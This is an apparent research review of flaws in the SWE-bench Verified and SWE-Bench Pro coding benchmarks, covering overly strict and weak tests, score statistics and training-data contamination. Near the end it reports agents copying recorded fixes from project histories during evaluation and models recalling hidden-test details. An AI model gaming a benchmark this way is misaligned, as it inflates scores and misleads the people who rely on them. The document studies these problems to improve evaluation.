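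OpenAI's 59.4% applies to a selection of tasks that o3 often failed, not to Verified as a whole. Tests that reject correct work make capable models fail, so this selection will contain a larger share of unfair tasks than the full set. If the rate held for all 500 tasks, about 297 would have serious faults. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, yet the best model had already resolved about 404 tasks, which would have to include at least about 200 of the faulty ones.

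The audit does give a minimum share of 16.4% (82 / 500), which assumes that none of the other 362 tasks had a fault. Leaving out the seven tasks with "other" faults, which OpenAI does not describe, lowers the minimum to 15%. The true share is probably higher, because o3 could pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choices as the human author or by reproducing the fix from its training data.

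*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates the rate for the full set using two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model reads the problem statement and the tests, but not the repository or the human fix. It then judges whether every reasonable, correct fix by a competent developer would pass the fail-to-pass tests. The models answer on a scale from 1 to 4, and a task counts as unfair only if both give it a 3 or 4.

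By this method, 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) have tests that demand too much. To check the models, Aggarwal and Hu ran them on 206 tasks for which they already had an answer from human reviews or agents' results. The two models flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. These error rates allow a correction. If t is the true share of unfair tasks, r the share of unfair tasks that the models flag and f the share of fair tasks they flag by mistake, then:

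flagged share = r·t + f·(1 − t), so t = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

For Verified, this gives (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043), or about 22%, almost the same as the uncorrected figure. However, the 206 tasks were clear-cut cases, and the models may make more mistakes on borderline ones.

Both models gave the highest score to 39 of the 117 tasks, in which the tests check how the author wrote the fix. The faults in the other 78 are mild. Their tests accept only one result where several would be reasonable. In `django-16667`, for example, a date form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. According to the issue, the form only needs to stop crashing, but the test passes only if the form returns the exact text `0-0-0`.

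Some tests contradict the issue. In `pylint-4661`, a user wanted pylint to stop storing data in its own folder and follow a common standard, which the issue describes as putting program data under `~/.local/share`. The test requires pylint's cache directory instead. None of the 30 highest-scoring public submissions to the Verified leaderboard passed, even though one used the location named in the issue.

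Aggarwal and Hu also tested the models' verdicts by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tasks' tests wherever they checked details the issue left open, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the same 30 submissions, and 61% passed. To see how much looser tests alone raise the pass rate, they also made the model loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, and five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 passes.

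The difference suggests that the judges are detecting something real, but 61% overestimates how many patches were correct. For instance, the loosened test for `pylint-4661` would accept a folder such as `/tmp/pylint`, which nobody asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 also both loosened the tests and served as a judge, so its judgments are not independent of the loosened tests.

### Why did METR find only one case in 27?

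METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports a much lower rate. While studying whether maintainers would merge agents' fixes, it had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench's tests. The patches covered 27 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them (3.7%).

METR did not choose this small sample at random. The patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with any true rate from below 1% to about 19%.

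METR and OpenAI both examined failures but selected them differently. A single failure was enough for a patch to enter METR's check. METR's study included agents as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and weaker agents' failures are more often caused by wrong code. OpenAI picked tasks that a stronger model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts, so those failures are more likely to come from a fault in the task.

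Aggarwal and Hu's results show how much this selection matters. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 top submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 27 solved. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the share of tasks whose pull request does not match the issue. It was 41% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved and 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 had solved. Their overall figure of 13.6% includes tasks whose human fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, so it is not another estimate of unfair tests.

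OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, whereas METR could find a wrongful rejection only if an agent had actually written a fix that a maintainer would accept. The maintainers had high standards, accepting only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had already merged.

Suppose that 30% of METR's 27 issues had unfair tests, that the agents wrote a sound fix for half of those, and that maintainers accepted 68% of the sound fixes. The check would then find about 2.8 wrongful rejections on average (27 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.68). Finding only one would not be surprising, so METR's result is compatible with a fairly large number of unfair tests.

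METR used its low figure of 4% to justify treating every failed patch as one that maintainers would reject. That assumption is harder to defend for stronger agents. The 30 submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied had 3,838 failures in total, and 35% of those passed once the tests were loosened. Some of the patches that then passed are probably wrong, but nearly 90% of them would have to be wrong to bring the rate down to 4%.

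### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other companies to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead of Verified. This seemed reasonable because Deng and colleagues had engineers clarify Pro's problem statements and remove ambiguous tests.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, urged people not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude. The most common problem was tests that check too little, but one task, from the project flipt, has a test that rejects correct solutions. The human-written solution made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". When asked whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, the operator should return true, but the test requires false. A commenter who had audited all the tasks estimated that agents cannot solve 15% to 24%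 of them because of ambiguities or overly strict tests.

OpenAI published its own audit of Pro's 731 public tasks in July. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

- In the agent-assisted review, AI agents explored each task's code, ran tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
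- In the human review, five trained software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the human fix before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. It withdrew its recommendation of Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

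The 30% includes tests that are too easy to pass as well as tests that reject correct work. OpenAI sorts the faults into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) describes an example from Open Library in which the prompt specifies one space but the test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

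Low-coverage tests instead let incomplete work pass. The human reviewers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%. Subtracting those tasks lowers the flagged shares to 24.7% and 23.3%. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks can reject correct work, and most of the gap between 200 and 249 flagged tasks comes from tests that check too little. This calculation assigns each task one main fault, although the human reviewers often selected several.

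A model can sometimes pass a broken task. OpenAI cites a top score of 80.3% on Pro, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the human reviewers were right that 249 tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least 105 of them. Some of these have low-coverage tests, and in others the model may have guessed the missing detail or already known it.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. According to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Pro in an independent index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But researchers elsewhere have reached similar or higher figures. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 258 of Pro's public tasks (35%), 115 of them with the highest score. Their standard is stricter, because they count a task as flawed even if most developers would make the choice its test requires. They also had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair, so they could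 not measure how often the models wrongly flag a fair task.

### The response from Pro's makers

Scale AI released a corrected version of Pro in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. The paper reports repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. That is 480 in total (66%), more than OpenAI had called broken.

Not all 480 tasks rejected correct solutions. The paper counts each task once, under its main defect:

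| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 | 19% |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | 2% |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | 34% |
| The tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 5% |
| The instructions give away part of the answer | 18 | 4 | 3% |
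| Other | 15 | 6 | 3% |

The first two rows contain 156 tasks, or 21%, which is close to the 23% to 25% derived from OpenAI's audit. In a typical task, from the security scanner vuls, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions implied that if it could not read an application's name, it should use the folder name, `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the human-written code removes the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues added the need to remove the ending to the instructions.

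Faulty grading software or environments, the largest group of defects, can reject correct solutions in ways that a reviewer reading only the issue and tests could easily miss. One flipt task requires a change to the program's settings, and a careful agent also updates the example settings file. The hidden test patch edits the same file, so the grading software can't apply it and the agent fails. Clashes like this caused 44 failed runs across two models. Other tasks failed because the software ran every test in the repository and ran out of memory or time. Dan and colleagues don't report how many correct patches these defects rejected. The 34% is the share of tasks they had to change, and the share that produced wrong grades may be much lower.

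To check each repair to a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix wrote a solution from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Before the repairs, 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions had not been solved by any of the agent setups they tried.

Claude Opus 5 now resolves 638 of the 642 tasks remaining in the new version, and at least one leading model has solved each of the 642, so none is impossible. But the models may have memorized some of the fixes, which were public before the models existed, so their success does not prove that the tests would accept every correct solution.

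## How often do the tests accept wrong solutions, and what do both errors do to a score?

A patch can also pass the tests and still be wrong. Most estimates for SWE-bench Verified put the share of passing patches that are wrong between 8% and 20%, depending on how the researchers looked for mistakes. Accepting wrong patches raises an agent's score and rejecting correct ones lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out, but together they make it harder to tell agents apart.

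Developers write a pull request's tests to check their own fix. They test the reported case and perhaps a few others that came up while they were working. They have little reason to test for mistakes they did not make, so the tests can miss mistakes in an agent's patch that solves the problem another way. Running the tests before and after the human fix does not reveal this weakness, because neither run includes the agent's patch.

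*UTBoost* gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task `seaborn-3010` is to make `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, handle missing data. A patch from an IBM agent removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the original test because x and y are missing the same number of values there, but it raises the error when values are missing only from x.

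Researchers who built automatic repair programs had found years earlier that tests can accept wrong patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite a 2015 study of 84 machine-made patches for Defects4J bugs. All 84 passed the tests, but only 11 were correct. Unlike SWE-bench's agents, those programs could see the tests, so the agents' passing patches should be correct much more often, but it was unclear how much more.

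### Running all of a project's tests

Because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, an agent can break behavior covered by other test files and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu measured how often this happens, using all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ran every test file in each project, reran failing tests to rule out flaky ones, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing whitespace.

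Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passes. In `django-13279`, for instance, an agent had to make Django store login sessions in an older format under a certain setting. Its patch passed the selected tests but failed a test in another file, because Django's existing function for reading the old format could not read the sessions the patch stored.

Running every test, as *Multi-SWE-bench* does, would remove this weakness but would take more computing. It would still catch only the mistakes that the developers' existing tests cover.

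### Comparing patches with the human fix

To look for other mistakes, Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff, a program that searches for inputs on which an agent's patch and the human fix behave differently. It runs the developers' tests and traces which functions lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the relevant functions, and prompts it to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. It runs each such test 20 times on both versions to exclude flaky results.

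PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests. A different result can still be correct, so Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

One of the wrong patches is for `sympy-22714`. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates even for a point that had none. The agent's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removes the error, but it also allows points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy should reject. The human fix corrects the check instead.

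`matplotlib-25311` is an undecided case about a crash when saving a figure to a file. The human fix and the agent's patch both stop the crash. After the figure is loaded again, the human fix leaves its drawing canvas accessible, while the agent's patch leaves it empty. The issue does not specify which behaviour the user needs.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, for a total of about 97, or 11% of the 877. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Most of the uncertainty comes from issues that are too vague, and better tests would not resolve it.

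| Agent | Published score | After all developer tests | After also removing every patch PatchDiff flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | at most 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | at most 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | at most 38.6% |

The last column is far too low as an estimate of correct work because it also excludes patches that may be fine. But it shows that a lead can depend on unclear cases. LearnByInteract leads OpenHands by 7.2 points in the published scores but by only 2.2 points without the flagged patches.

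### UTBoost's added tests

*UTBoost* also compares each passing patch with the human fix, but it aims to add lasting tests to the benchmark. GPT-4o picks the files, functions and lines where new tests belong, then writes the tests, for about $1.60 per task. When an agent's patch and the human fix give different results, two researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak.

They found weak tests in 26 of Verified's 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (16%) failed the new tests. This percentage covers only tasks already known to have weak tests, so it is a poor estimate of the share of all passing patches that are wrong. Correcting the faulty log reader exposed 79 wrong patches, two of which were already among the 92, so 169 patches in total should not have passed.

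The effect on scores was small. The top 14 agents each lost between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. Eleven of the 45 agents changed rank, mostly because their scores were already close. Amazon's agent had led the one from the start-up devlo, 55.0% to 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%.

The method can miss a great deal. It needs a passing patch to compare with the human fix, so it does not work on tasks that no agent has solved. A model also writes the tests without access to a wrong patch, so they may not cover the cases where one would fail.

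### SWE-ABS: writing wrong fixes on purpose

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a later, more aggressive approach from the lead researcher on *UTBoost*. It uses a model to write deliberately wrong fixes that pass the tests, which software engineers call mutants, and then uses them to improve the tests. Its two stages both use GPT-5 by default.

In the first stage, the model tries to test all the code that matters to the fix:

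1. It reads the issue, the human fix and the original tests, and writes new tests that include unusual cases.
2. It rereads its tests for details that only the human fix would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program finds the lines that the human fix affects or depends on within the same function or class. The model writes more tests for any of these lines that the tests do not yet run.

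In the second stage, the model attacks the result:

1. It writes up to two mutants for each task. Each must pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake related to the issue.
2. Three model judgments, decided by majority vote, establish whether each mutant is relevant and really behaves differently from the human fix. On a sample of 100 mutants, these verdicts agreed with human ones 98% of the time.
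3. If a wrong mutant passes the improved tests, the model adds a test to catch it. If a mutant turns out to be equivalent to the human fix but fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One task requires astropy to ignore capitalisation when it reads a text format called QDP, in which the word `NO` marks a missing value. A mutant that accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No` is incorrect, but it passes the original tests because they try only the first two spellings.

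Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and at least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points.

*UTBoost*'s tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, across 10 tasks. This is fewer than the 26 tasks in the earlier paper, probably because newer agents make fewer of the mistakes those tests catch.

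Most of the effect of *SWE-ABS* came from its initial tests, which alone lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points. Testing more of the relevant code increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants increased it to 14.6. A stronger model that can explore the code and run its tests therefore seems to matter more than the mutants, although the mutants exposed weak tests in another 53 tasks.

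### Are the new tests too strict?

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only lower the number that pass or leave it unchanged. A lower score is therefore not evidence that the new tests are right. They could be too strict, as OpenAI found many of the original tests were.

Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that those for 53 tasks were too strict. In `pytest-7205`, for example, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The human fix happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to do the same. Yu and colleagues removed or loosened such tests before calculating the results above. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches (15.2%) and the average loss is 11.2 points.

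The repaired tests may still be too strict. Subtracting one set of results from the other shows that they reject at least one patch in 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). These tasks may originally have had unusually weak tests, but the repairs may also have left some overly strict requirements in place.

The paper describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the second figure for *SWE-ABS*. Yu and colleagues read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of mistake, including 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, but they had no category for patches that were correct.

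Some of the rejected patches are clearly wrong. Sphinx, which produces documentation from Python code, should display the expression `A[()]` unchanged, but one agent's patch turns it into `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

Others are debatable. In `django-10973`, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, so they fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. But according to Yu and colleagues' summary, the only change requested in the issue is the new way of passing the password. Wang, Pradel and Liu might well have classed these patches as undecided.

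The result also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 tasks, tests written with GPT-5 lowered scores by 19.4 points on average, while those written with the open model GLM-4.7 lowered them by 15.9. Both found weak tests in 31 of the tasks. This agreement supports the claim that many of the original tests are weak, but the difference in scores makes the exact number of wrong patches less certain.

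In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, generated tests rejected 16 of 257 Java patches that people had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were mistaken and the other six rejections were false alarms. If a similar proportion of the rejections in *SWE-ABS* were false alarms, the share of passing patches that are wrong would be closer to 12% than 20%. This is only a rough guess because the two sets of patches are so different, but it is close to the 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for earlier agents.

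### Weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed and found weak tests in 97 (65%). Agents' scores on this sample fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

The LessWrong audit of Pro also found many tests that check too little. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that people with an invitation be able to register without giving an email address, but both tests supply one. NodeBB's developers had adapted old tests to a change in how the code is called but had not added any for the new feature.

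The flipt task from the same audit produces both kinds of error because its test requires the "is not one of" operator to return the wrong answer. The test rejects a correct implementation of the operator and accepts one that repeats the developers' mistake. The developers later corrected the operator, but the benchmark uses the earlier test.

Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both error rates on Pro in May 2026. It had ten model configurations attempt 30 random tasks three times each and used a language model to judge the patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve reports rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The company has a commercial interest in this comparison and the sample is small, but few other studies measure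 both errors on the same patches.

### How the two errors change a score

Suppose an agent really solves a share s of the tasks. The tests reject a share r of its correct solutions and accept a share a of its wrong ones. Its observed resolve rate is then:

observed rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

The first part is the correct work that passes, and the second is the wrong work that passes. As an illustration, take s = 0.80, r = 0.16 and a = 0.20. The observed rate is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.712, or 71.2%. On 500 tasks, the results would be:

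| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 336 | 64 | 400 |
| Wrong solutions | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 356 | 144 | 500 |

The score is 8.8 points too low, and 64 of the 144 failures (44%) are correct solutions. Failures are less reliable than passes here because a strong agent produces many more correct solutions than wrong ones, so there are more correct solutions for overly strict tests to reject.

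The same error rates can raise a weaker agent's score. An agent that solved nothing would score 20%, and one that solved everything would score 84%. The errors cancel out when the true solve rate s equals a / (a + r), which is about 56% here. Scores are too high for agents below that rate and too low for agents above it.

The same errors bring scores closer together. If two agents have true rates s₁ and s₂ and the same error rates, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

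observed gap = (s₁ − s₂)(1 − r − a)

In the example, 1 − r − a is 0.64. A second agent that really solves 70% of the tasks would score 64.8%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.4 points. Datacurve's error rates for Pro would reduce the same gap to about 6.8 points.

These inputs are only illustrative. The value of r comes from OpenAI's audit of Verified, in which at least 16% of the tasks had serious faults. But a faulty task's tests do not reject every correct solution, and the tests for a task without a known fault may reject some.

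The 19.78% from *SWE-ABS* is the share of passing patches that are wrong, so it differs from a, the share of wrong patches that pass, although the numbers look alike. Converting one into the other also requires knowing how many patches failed. For simplicity, the table assumes that every failed patch was wrong.

| Evidence on wrong patches | Attempts that passed | Passed but wrong | Failed | Implied a |
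|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 58.5% | 4.5% | 41.5% | 10% |
| PatchDiff with human inspection | 58.5% | 6.4% | 41.5% | 13% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 73.6% | 14.6% | 26.4% | 36% |

If some of the failed patches were correct, there were fewer wrong patches in total, so a would be higher. The 0.20 in the example is therefore plausible for Verified, but so are values well above and below it.

The formula for the gap also assumes that the tests' error rates are the same for both agents, but the evidence suggests they differ. Under the *SWE-ABS* tests, the original leader lost 16.6 points, while an agent from Sonar lost only 10.8, dropping from 75.0% to 64.2% but moving from eighth place to second. If the new tests are mostly right, the original tests ranked these two agents in the wrong order, and applying the same correction factor to every score would not fix that.

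### How much of a gap could be chance?

Even with perfect tests, a score on 500 tasks is only an estimate of how an agent would do on similar tasks. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary from one random set of tasks to another, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 71.2% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 points. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 67% to 75%.

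The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the two agents had attempted separate sets of 500 tasks, the 95% range for the 6.4-point gap would be about 5.8 points either way, so the gap would barely be statistically significant. Without test errors, the gap would be 10 points, and the range would be about 5.3 points either way. A benchmark would need almost three times as many tasks to detect the smaller gap as reliably as the larger one.

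Agents attempt the same tasks, which makes comparisons more precise. Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help show which is better, and there are few of these when both agents score near 100%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports results the company collected itself, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. First and third place differ by four tasks. Even if Opus 5 solved every task that GPT-5.6 Sol did plus four more, two equally good models that differed on four tasks would split them that unevenly one time in eight.

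These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but 231 of Verified's 500 tasks come from Django. An agent that is good at Django tasks has an advantage on all of them, so the uncertainty about its performance on Python projects in general is larger than the formula gives. Adding tasks from more projects would reduce this uncertainty but not the errors in the tests.

### How can a model score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

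A broken task gives an unreliable result, and a model can often still pass it. According to OpenAI, the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of Pro's tasks were impossible, no model could have scored more than 70%.

With 30% of the 731 tasks broken, 512 are sound, so a model that passed 587 tasks (80.3%) must have passed at least 75 broken ones. The number is probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have passed every sound task. For example, a model that passed 92% of the sound tasks and 53% of the broken ones would get the same score.

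Low-coverage tests make some broken tasks easier to pass, but they cannot fully explain the model's passes on broken tasks. OpenAI's human reviewers chose low coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks. By their count, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks, so even if it passed all the low-coverage ones, at least 36 of the broken tasks it passed had some other main fault.

A model can also guess a detail that the instructions leave out, perhaps from clues in the surrounding code, or know it from training. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen Verified's problems in training were more likely to succeed because they had this extra information.

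Finally, an agent may find the recorded fix while working. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, cut off access to those histories and the internet, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, gmagazine reports.

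The same puzzle is more extreme on Verified. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, although OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 82. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the faulty tasks. With r = 0.16 and a = 0.20, the formula cannot produce a score above 84%, so those error rates cannot apply to this model. Either the faulty tests reject correct work far less often than the number of faulty tasks suggests, or the model has learned or can infer what they check for.

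## Have the models already seen the answers?

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the issue, the fix and the tests, which is called contamination. Solution leakage occurs when the agent can find the answer while working on the task, for instance because the issue contains it. People who run a benchmark can stop leakage by removing the answer, but they cannot undo contamination in a model that has already been trained.

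In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on pull requests from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, so the researchers concluded that models were unlikely to be solving issues by reproducing a newer version of the code. But the models solved so few tasks that the comparison could have detected only a very large difference. Claude 2, the best of them, solved 110 tasks across all years.

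By February 2026, OpenAI had found that all three leading models it questioned could reproduce the human fix, or the exact wording of the problem statement, for some Verified tasks. It stopped reporting Verified scores partly for this reason. Other researchers have found signs that models remember these tasks, but it is harder to establish how much this raises the models' scores.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

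In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, then asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the human fix changed. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 got 76% right.

A model can do well on this test without remembering the task. Of the 500 issues in Verified, 135 contain a file path or an import statement. A programmer who has used Django for years could also guess that a problem with `ModelBackend` belongs in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. For comparison, Liang and colleagues ran the same test on three other sets of tasks:

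- 200 random SWE-bench tasks that are not in Verified
- 217 newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects, mostly created after the benchmark's data ended
- 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including pandas and PyTorch

| Tasks | o3 names a correct file | The same, for issues that give no path | Overlap between Claude Opus 4's functions and the fixed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
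| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

The paper's text gives a maximum of 53% for the other popular projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4. Either way, the best result is at least 20 points lower than on Verified. Project size may explain some of this gap, since PyTorch has far more files to choose from than flask or requests.

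The newer issues make a better comparison because they come from the same projects as the old ones. Verified's issues are clearer than most, which may explain why o3 does better on them than on other SWE-bench tasks, but their clarity cannot explain the further drop from 69% to 59%. That drop could come from o3's memory of the old tasks or from its outdated knowledge of the projects, because a newer issue may concern a file that did not exist when o3 was trained.

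The last column of the table comes from a second test. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human fix changes, gave the model the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the missing functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also appear in the fixed code. For Claude Opus 4, that share was about twice as high on Verified as on newer issues from the same projects.

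A bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model can get a high overlap with the fixed version by remembering the old one, which an agent would see in the repository anyway. Liang and colleagues checked for this by also comparing each answer with the old version. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version, but only by a few percentage points. On the newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the old version.

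In a third test, the models saw only the lines just before each change and had to continue the code. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of Verified tasks. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so they have no figure for how often models would match a fix they had not seen by guessing. That could happen fairly often when the changed passage is one short line.

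### Questioning models about particular tasks

For each Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, human fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to elicit any prior knowledge of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could adapt its questions, change the other model's general instructions, and write the first words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. When the evidence of prior knowledge was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task itself.

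Given only the ID `django__django-11099`, Gemini reproduced the issue, which is about usernames that end in a line break. It also gave the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the correct line numbers.

The other published examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 recited the two lines that fix `django__django-11451` but put them in the wrong place. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from astropy word for word, along with the code below it. The human fix for that task, `astropy__astropy-13236`, deletes those lines, so Claude was recalling code that any agent would find in the repository. GPT-5's question had also already mentioned the behaviour to be removed.

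OpenAI does not say how many tasks produced strong evidence. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate for all of Verified. People split each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them to a model over several rounds. At first the model saw only the task's ID and a few general pieces. After each round, the reviewers checked whether the model had produced anything specific to the task that was not yet in the prompt.

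Every model Chen and colleagues tested showed signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, or at least 90 tasks, each model reproduced part of the patch or the tests. The smaller figure is a better guide to how many fixes the models have memorized, because the larger one includes tasks on which a model named only an affected file or function, which it might do from general knowledge of the project. The smaller figure may still include lucky guesses, since a short fix can be easy to predict once most of the issue is visible. Chen and colleagues do not report the same test on tasks too new to be in the models' training data, which would show how common such guesses are.

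### Does remembering a task help a model solve it?

The clearest example of memory helping a model is `django__django-14725`. Django can show several forms on one page for editing database records, and the issue is a request for a way to stop people from adding new records there. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a mention of an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The model had evidently learned this from Django's release notes, because the code it was working on did not yet have the parameter.

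GPT-5.2 only had to remember one parameter name from public documentation, not the patch. An agent that built the same feature but called the parameter `allow_new` would fail the tests. Memory is therefore especially useful on tasks with unfair tests. A strong model can often work out the fix for a fair task, but here it has to remember or guess the name.

This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. If memorization explains all 31, which OpenAI does not claim, it added 6.2 points to the model's score on Verified.

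*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports similar behaviour on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. While solving nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests; the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task gives no ranges. Vocal ranges are also in music textbooks, so this example is less conclusive than `edit_only`.

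A model may recall a task when asked about it but not use that memory to solve it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions. Identical answers would suggest memorisation, since answers that the model works out should vary between sessions.

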